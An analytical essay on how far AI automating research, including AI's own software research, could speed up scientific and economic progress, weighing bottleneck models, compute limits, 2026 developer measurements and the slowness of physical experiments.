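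Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. They estimate that raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point gain in capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that productivity has risen by about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

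By that measure, the software loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs to sustain itself, and it seems to be getting stronger. The calculation is very rough because engineers' own reports of how much faster they work are weak evidence, and AI companies have published almost nothing about how much of their research computing goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

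## When AI does only some of the research tasks

AI might one day do all software research, but in most other fields people would keep some of the work. Benjamin Jones uses his model of research tasks to calculate how much progress could speed up in those fields. The model applies to any measurable goal, from the efficiency of a solar cell to survival after a cancer diagnosis. Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter, θ, and his main value, θ = −1, corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

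In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget. For each task, its managers choose a person or a machine, whichever gets more done per dollar. They then divide the money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in the laboratory. Progress would then speed up by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

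where s is the share of the budget that machines took beforehand. US and OECD statistics put labour's share of research spending at around two-thirds, so Jones sets s to one-third. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, and the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times.

To see where this number comes from, suppose a project takes twelve months, with its steps done one after another. Machines do four months of the work and people do the other eight. If the machines' steps become instant, the project takes eight months, so it runs 1.5 times as fast. The machines now cost almost nothing, so the laboratory can hire more people with the third of its budget that used to go to machines. With 50 percent more staff, the remaining steps take five months and ten days, and the project runs 2.25 times as fast as it did originally.

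Most of the gain comes well before machines are infinitely good. In the same formula, making machines ten times better speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and making them a hundred times better speeds it up by a factor of 2.0.

Even a ceiling of 2.25 is too high for AI without robots, because the budget for machines also pays for microscopes, particle accelerators, electricity and buildings. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44.

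AI can raise the ceiling much further by taking over work that people do now. Jones calculates that if AI took over 25 percent of human research tasks, and all machines became infinitely good, progress could be at most 4 times as fast. If AI took over 90 percent, the ceiling would be 225 times. The right-hand column of the table extends his formula to a laboratory where half of the machine tasks, such as running microscopes, don't improve.

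| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Ceiling if all machine tasks improve | Ceiling if half of them improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | No ceiling | 36 times |

Jones defines transformative AI by a tenfold speed-up, which requires AI to take over about half of the research tasks people now do, however intelligent the AI is. If half of the machine tasks don't improve, AI must take over 78 percent. Amodei's millions of geniuses in a data centre would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up in any field where people still had to do more than half of their present tasks themselves. On Erdil and Barnett's count, AI could do six of medical scientists' 14 tasks, which would limit the speed-up to about seven times, or a little over three if half of the machine tasks don't improve.

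Once AI does more than half of the tasks, taking over more of them reduces how good it has to be to reach a given speed-up. According to Jones, a tenfold speed-up requires machines about 100 times better than today's if AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, but only ten times better if it takes over 80 percent.

But automating more tasks achieves little if the machines are mediocre. If machines do half the tasks on a third of the budget, and then take over the rest without improving, progress speeds up only 2.25 times. If the machines were barely worth using, progress would not speed up at all, because the laboratory would pay as much for them as it had paid the people.

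These immediate gains fade as ideas get harder to find. With β at 3.1, a 1.44-fold speed-up across all research would eventually leave technology about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise be. A fourfold speed-up would leave it 56 percent higher, and a 36-fold speed-up would leave it about 3.2 times as high.

Jones points out that modest speed-ups could still matter a great deal. He estimates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, about a 1.44-fold increase, and stayed there for 150 years, living standards would end up 50 times higher than today. A single improvement in AI could not sustain that faster growth, though.

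### Evidence on how strong the bottlenecks are

All these ceilings depend on σ. At σ = 0.3, the basic ceiling falls from 2.25 to 1.8, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 70 percent of human tasks instead of about half. At σ = ⅔, the basic ceiling rises to 3.4, and taking over 30 percent is enough for a tenfold speed-up.

Jones's main evidence for a value near 0.5 is a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated how different people's contributions combine into a joint result, separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They concluded that σ is below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. With σ this low, a weak contributor holds back a team's result more than an equally strong one improves it.

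Jones acknowledges in a footnote that their study varied the people and not the machines, but he argues that the same principles apply. However, no team in the data had a member who could do a million times as much work as the others, so using the estimate for AI assumes that σ stays the same far outside the range in which Ahmadpoor and Jones measured it.

Jones also argues from past inventions in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk he gave to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (Jones, 2026). He says that statistical software can run a regression with a million observations in seconds, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Analysing data is a large part of what economists do, yet economics doesn't seem to be advancing ten times faster than it used to. He admits that progress in economics is hard to measure.

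Another problem with this argument is that economics may have become harder as economists answered the easier questions. In that case, the software could have sped up research a great deal while the harder questions kept the overall pace the same. So we can't use the history of statistical software to distinguish a low σ from a high β.

According to Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes in her discussion of his paper that computers radically improved key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people. A telescope that collects more data, for example, needs more people to decide what to look for.

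Jones makes a similar point about AlphaFold. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a drug, but they still have to find a compound that acts on the protein and test it in cells, animals and people. He expects AlphaFold to speed up the discovery of cancer drugs, but by much less than a factor of ten.

Measurements from laboratories that use AI would be better evidence, but MIT has disowned the best-known study because it had no confidence in the data. That 2024 paper, by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported a 44 percent increase in discoveries at a company's materials laboratory. Jones suggests measuring σ more directly by breaking real projects into tasks, deliberately varying how much AI or human effort goes into each, and seeing how the finished result changes.

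### What Jones and Tonetti simulate

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an even lower σ, 0.3, for the whole economy. They base it on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A review of many such estimates found a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks.

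They also point to spending on computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, since each computer becomes less valuable when other inputs are scarce. All this evidence concerns the production of ordinary goods and services, so it supports a low σ in research only if research works the same way.

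In this model, anything that automates production automates research equally, because research has no tasks of its own and firms spend a fixed share of output on it. New ideas improve machines much more than people. In the version based on American private business, 1 percent more ideas makes machines about 4 percent better at their tasks and people only 0.5 percent better. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks, output rises and more money goes to research.

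Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks, 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. This supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the number of tasks machines do matters more than how well they do them.

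The estimates of automation are weak, however. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. In an earlier draft, they called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their estimate of how fast machines improved relative to people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

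They simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the past pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the January 2026 draft, this gain was 19 percent.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. By May 2026, Charles Jones was presenting a version of this simulation in which growth reaches 13 percent.

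Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if people always have to do 3 percent of tasks. In the simulation based on the past, this makes almost no difference for 75 years. Growth eventally falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

In both simulations, machines can take over physical work, so neither describes automated research without robots. Without robots, people would keep far more than 3 percent of tasks, and the economy would reach the limit much sooner. This matters most for the fast simulation, because its explosion depends on machines taking over the last tasks.

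### Why the two formulas differ

A simpler calculation in the same paper is closer to AI without robots. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. Their formula for the gain is

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is again the share of spending on the tasks that become free. With the same s and σ, Benjamin Jones's formula gives a gain of nearly 80 percent.

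The difference comes from what the laboratory or the economy does with the money it saves. Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of all other work fixed, which in the twelve-month project means stopping at eight months. Benjamin Jones lets the laboratory spend the savings on the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1−s), or 1.5 when s is one-third.

The same choice affects the simpler example, where unlimited thinking at most doubled research input. If thinking had taken half the budget and all that money then went to experiments, research input would quadruple.

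One laboratory can hire more technicians at the going wage. Benjamin Jones considers taking wages as given a reasonable starting point because research and development is only around 3 percent of the economy. If every laboratory tried to hire technicians at once, their wages would rise and the savings would buy less extra bench work. The smaller gain is therefore more realistic for the first few years, and the larger one becomes possible as more people train for laboratory jobs. Some steps, like waiting for a battery to age, don't go faster however many people a laboratory hires.

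For the whole economy, moving the savings to other tasks would mean retraining accountants and analysts as electricians or nurses. Jones and Tonetti leave this out of the simple calculation, but workers do move between tasks in their full simulations.

### Objections to slow growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders to bottlenecks. Optimists can argue either that AI will take over the remaining tasks sooner than the models assume or that σ is higher than the models assume.

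The blogger at Bayesian Investor argues that automation will happen faster. He notes that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect recent AI. Citing the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, he expects physical tasks to follow the same pattern, with general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks σ stops mattering for the forecast once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour.

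His argument doesn't apply to research without robots, where people still do the physical tasks and σ matters just as much. It also relies on evidence from computer tasks to predict progress in physical ones. He supports this extrapolation with examples of robots learning dexterous work, but it is much less certain than the trend in computer tasks.

The case for a higher σ is that AI could change how people do research as well as speed up individual steps. A team that could think for the equivalent of a thousand years before each experiment might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The simulated cell that Hassabis hopes for would replace many experiments. Studies of existing teams and tools can't rule this out, because no laboratory has had that much thinking available. But they do show that laboratories with much better instruments still needed people for many other tasks.

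The choice of σ could even change Jones and Tonetti's conclusion. Growth in their model becomes explosive if a measure of the feedback between ideas and output exceeds 1. In their simulation of continued past trends, this measure is 0.95 at σ = 0.3, which implies that growth would very slowly approach 19 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, their approximate formula gives 1.3. Growth in that simulation would then become explosive, though only if machines could keep taking over tasks.

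### A field that is nearly all thought

Benjamin Jones names mathematics and software design as fields where superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. The main tasks in pure mathematics are finding a question, proving the answer and checking the proof. A mathematics department spends almost nothing on machines, so s is close to zero. If people kept 10 percent of the tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 100 times, and if they kept 1 percent, it would be 10,000 times.

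AI has already produced a large amount of mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to check its logic, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

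The number of manuscripts doesn't measure how much faster mathematics is advancing. Some theorems matter far more than others, and mathematicians have to understand a result before they can build on it. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. Unless AI also takes over checking results and deciding which ones matter, these tasks could become the bottleneck.

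Errors matter more in research than in the tests AI companies use to compare models. A mathematics exam scores each answer separately, so 98 percent is an excellent result, but one mistake can ruin a long proof or a rocket. Benjamin Jones argues that checking for errors is therefore likely to remain an important task, and that AI able to check its own work reliably could take over a much larger share of research.

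Even very fast progress in mathematics alone would raise economic growth only modestly. Jones calls this the double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Suppose output depended on ten equally important fields with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. If one field became infinitely productive and the other nine stayed the same, output would rise by 11 percent.

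## AI research as the case that needs no laboratory

AI software research is the strongest case for accelerating progress without robots. Its experiments run on computers, so AI could change the code to test a new training method, start a training run and read the results without anyone handling materials. More efficient AI software also lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Mathematics needs no laboratory either, but new theorems don't add researchers in this way.

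AI research was advancing quickly before AI did much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. AI has since begun to contribute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that found ways to cut the training time of large language models by 1 percent.

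### The loop on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and an AI that can do everything its human researchers do. Let A stand for the efficiency of its AI software. The number of AI researchers the chips can run, and so research input R, is then proportional to A. With R replaced by A in the growth formula, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to

A^(λ−β)

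Progress speeds up by itself if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 15 percent faster, so after ten doublings it is four times as fast as at the start. If β is 1.2 instead, progress slows to a quarter of its original speed after ten doublings.

The formula shows that even fully automated AI research would slow down if each improvement made the next one too much harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, thought a software-only explosion about as likely as not if thinking were the only input to research.

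### Experiments compete for the same chips

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Someone who proposes a new way of training models has to train some to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock has to divide it between thinking and testing. More chips can come only from factories, which people would still have to build.

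How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out the condition for an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments and the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is 1, λ times thinking's share of research input has to exceed β. With a share of one-half and λ = 1, β has to be below 0.5, well under the value of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Software progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

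A σ below 1 still allows a temporary acceleration. Erdil and Barnett take a value of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's study of how American manufacturers substitute between workers and machines. They say a value that low would be enough to end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. The table applies it to a company where thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, the number of experiments stays fixed and λ is 1.

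| Gain in software efficiency | Research input compared with the start | Progress is still accelerating if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.0 times | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 0.27 |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times | 0 |

With β at 0.3, for example, progress would speed up until efficiency had risen about sevenfold, and would then be only about 20 percent faster than at the start. After that it would slow down.

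Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research and that they can't rule out a value of 1 or more. Factories are a poor guide to it because a researcher may be able to replace some experiments with more careful thought, which a machinist can't do with parts.

Better software may also reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. If a test run and an AI researcher each need half as many chips, the company can run twice as many of both. The two inputs then grow together, so neither holds back the other, and the condition is again that λ is greater than β, whatever the value of σ.

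This is the strongest reply to the compute objection, but it works only if tests on models of constant ability keep yielding useful discoveries. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests they might not. It found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some improvements may help only when more chips are available. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that companies looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have the chips. A company with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods and find them.

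### What four companies' budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wants to do. Under that assumption, a company will use more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ can be estimated from the size of the increase.

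The dataset had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where available and otherwise from sources like job postings. The price of computing power came from chip rental rates.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes thinking and computing power easy substitutes. The price of a calculation had fallen steeply relative to wages, and the companies had responded by spending a larger share of their money on computing.

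The second estimate uses a different definition of an experiment. AI models grew enormously over the decade, and a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so this estimate is based on how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company could afford. Experiments of that size became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. Companies nevertheless shifted their spending towards experiments, as they would if experiments were indispensable. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

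A software explosion is therefore possible under one estimate and almost impossible under the other. The first estimate uses better data. But if it were right, adjusting for the size of the models should not have changed the answer, and the adjustment changed it completely.

The second has a serious data flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant in a calculation meant to show how companies trade experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third ratio also fits poorly with the estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing that year, though the two figures may classify training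 runs differently.

Forecasts should not rely much on either number. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest an experiment in which companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new model, Astra, for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, and work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, but this doesn't show how well more thinking could replace chips.

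### What the developers measured in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and the largest of these measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025.

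In September, Anthropic published an index that rates AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude does none of the measured work fully autonomously. The index is not based on a standard method, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risks.

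OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what researchers delegate.

Tests of AI models' research skill have had mixed results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, set a similar task with code that was much harder to improve. It used NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly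 as possible. They had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human progress costs about $2,500 for each further 1 percent.

The two results are consistent if AI finds the easy improvements quickly and then stalls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only some of them. On Anthropic's test, nearly all the fruit was still on the tree. If this holds in general, adding more copies of the same AI model would soon stop helping, and progress would depend on the next model being able to find harder improvements.

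There is some evidence that newer models can judge what to do next in a research project. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong direction and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher made a poor decision, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

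The overall pace of research matters most for growth, and here the gains look much smaller. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's employee survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

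Bottlenecks would explain why eight times as much code came with less than twice the pace. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new limit at Anthropic. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

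Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the software loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs, relying on the Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding agent in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and a self-sustaining loop requires 15 percent. If Anthropic's research is less than twice as fast, the gain is at most about 4 percent per point, and the loop has less than a third of the strength it needs.

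Their formulas allow a second check. Older estimates imply that making AI researchers one index point more capable is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more of them. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15 percent, this share would have to be between half and all of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with staff and experiments, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

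The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain when all improvements in how companies build and run models are included. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. The loop would then already be self-sustaining if the staff's estimate were right, but not if Anthropic's own judgement of its pace were right. However, the growth in AI coding may mean that research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, in which case each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

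On balance, the evidence up to September 2026 suggests that using AI to improve AI speeds up research but does not yet create a loop that sustains its own acceleration. That could change, because gains in capability probably help research more now than equal gains did in the past. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### From better AI software to the wider economy

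If the loop took off but AI took over no new tasks in other research or in production, the economy would gain only because AI became cheaper and better at the work it already does. That gain would be limited because American businesses spend only about 3 percent of their income on computers, according to the figures Jones and Tonetti use. Even if better software made all of that computing free and unlimited, output would rise by about 3 percent under their formula if σ is 0.5, and by just over 1 percent if σ is 0.3. This would be a one-time gain, however fast the software kept improving.

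Some of the benefit would not appear in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that chatbots are worth far more to their users than the companies earn from them. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

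AI companies could spend their extra revenue on more chips to run more experiments, but they could add chips only as fast as factories supplied them. AI would have a larger effect on economic growth only if firms and laboratories gave it work that people do now. With far more efficient software, the chips that ran a thousand AI researchers could run a million. A battery company could rent as many of these researchers as it wanted, but it would still have to make and test every cell.

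## How physical experiments limit automated research

Making and testing a battery cell takes manual labor, equipment and time, and each can limit research without robots. A laboratory can train more people and buy more equipment, but however much it spends, it can't put a battery through five years of normal use in one year. How much these limits matter depends on how much of research is physical, which nobody has measured well.

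### How much of research needs hands

Erdil and Barnett's count for Epoch AI, a rough guide, found that abstract reasoning was enough for six of medical scientists' 14 tasks. Only one of the five tasks that the occupational survey ranks as most important, standardizing drug doses and manufacturing procedures, is among the six. Weighting all 14 tasks by importance lowers the share only slightly, from 43 to 40 percent.

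Their test was stricter than this question requires, because a task failed if it needed anything beyond language, logic and mathematics, such as operating complicated software or coordinating a team. Only three tasks clearly require someone to handle materials or be present: working safely with toxic substances, preparing tissue samples, and using equipment such as electron microscopes. Planning studies is mostly desk work, and four other tasks, such as investigating the cause of a disease, combine desk work and lab work.

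Between 7 and 11 of the 14 tasks are then cognitive. In Benjamin Jones's model, two-thirds of the research budget goes to people and one-third to machines. Suppose half of the machine tasks don't improve. If AI takes over 7 of the 14 human tasks, work that made up half of the budget stays as slow as before, and the speed-up is at most fourfold. If AI takes over 11 of them, that share falls to 31 percent and the maximum speed-up rises to about tenfold.

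A count of scientists' tasks doesn't show how many hours each one takes, and a scientist may spend three days on samples for every hour on a grant application. It also leaves out technicians, nurses and animal keepers, who do much of the physical work. The cognitive share of a whole laboratory's work is therefore probably lower than the share for its scientists.

Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: abstract reasoning, complex computer use and physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves handling things or managing long projects. Without robots, only the tasks that need physical presence would stay with people. The method is quick to repeat for other occupations, but GPT-4.5 was given only brief task descriptions, such as "Study animal and human health", which don't show how much of the work happens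 at a bench. Records of how laboratory staff spend their time would be much better evidence.

### What extra thinking cannot hurry

Amodei lists five limits on what more intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, human constraints and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Because of inherent complexity, even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, only slightly further ahead than people can today.

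Amodei thinks these limits would be strict at first and loosen over time. AI might invent a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals. But he expects some delay to remain, because experiments often have to follow one another and living things take time to grow. Work on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human trials often take years.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the effect of such delays on a whole project. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share p of the time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

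1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time and AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the whole project runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would run only twice as fast.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years from first idea to approval. The split in the table is illustrative. It fits the ranges Amodei gives, but real projects vary widely.

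| Stage | Thinking and paperwork (months) | Hands-on work (months) | Waiting (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound, with tests on cells | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Animal studies | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Human trials | 9 | 15 | 36 |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 27 | 51 |

If all the thinking, including the review of the application, took no time, the project would take 78 months and the drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. If officials still reviewed the application themselves at their present pace, the speed-up would be only 1.3 times. With instant thinking and review and unlimited skilled technicians, the project would still take 51 months, a speed-up of 2.4 times.

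Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small benefit can be detected only in a large group of patients. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. He expects that a very effective drug could get through trials and approval in about a year. That would cut the total time in the example to 39 months, a speed-up of 3.1 times. Better thinking would then save more time by producing a better drug than by speeding up the desk work.

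The vaccines are a favourable case, though, because trial volunteers catch the disease quickly during a pandemic, and the difference between vaccine and placebo soon becomes clear. In a trial of a drug for a slow disease, researchers have to wait for the disease to progress. Amodei recognizes this problem for treatments against ageing, which takes decades, and hopes for early signs in the body that researchers could measure instead.

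### Clancy and Besiroglu on bottlenecks

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much such obstacles would hold back an economy with very capable AI. Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, starts from a version of Aghion and colleagues' model in which research needs every one of its tasks. In that version, if machines did half of the tasks instantly and the people they replaced moved to the other half, the rate of progress would only double.

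Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch, replies that Clancy's argument requires many tasks, perhaps a quarter or more, to stay out of AI's reach. Even then, he thinks, automation could raise output 10- to 100-fold. The lower end of that range is consistent with Benjamin Jones's formula. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula gives a 16-fold gain if machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up three-quarters of all spending, whether people or machines do those tasks now. The gain is smaller if the remaining quarter includes waiting, which extra staff can't shorten.

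Clancy lists obstacles such as crops that have to grow, diseases that have to progress, and rockets that someone has to build and launch to find out whether they blow up. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to add up, though he doesn't think any one of them would prevent very fast growth.

Besiroglu and Clancy also estimated how likely explosive growth would be if AI could do the vast majority of human tasks. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade, whether or not it keeps accelerating. Besiroglu thought it 65 percent likely and Clancy 10 to 20 percent, though by the end Besiroglu was recommending a figure between 25 and 75 percent. Both estimates should be lower for research without robots, because automation would have to stop at the physical tasks, and Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely requires automation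 to accelerate or become complete.

Besiroglu argues that a thousand times more thinking would reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, because researchers could choose experiments better, replace some of them with predictions and run many at once. Clancy considers these arguments speculative. The evidence for them has improved since 2023, but unevenly.

### Choosing better experiments

Besiroglu points out that researchers rarely design experiments to yield as much information as possible. Amodei uses the history of CRISPR to suggest that a lack of good ideas has sometimes held research back. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it for gene editing. However, such examples are picked in hindsight and leave out the ideas that looked equally promising but failed in the lab.

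Picking an experiment from a list is easier than inventing one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of Adam, an early robot scientist that could choose among experiments on how microbes grow. People had already specified what Adam could do and measure. To invent an experiment, an AI has to find a procedure whose possible results would distinguish one hypothesis from its rivals. The procedure also has to work with the available materials and machines, and with samples that won't spoil.

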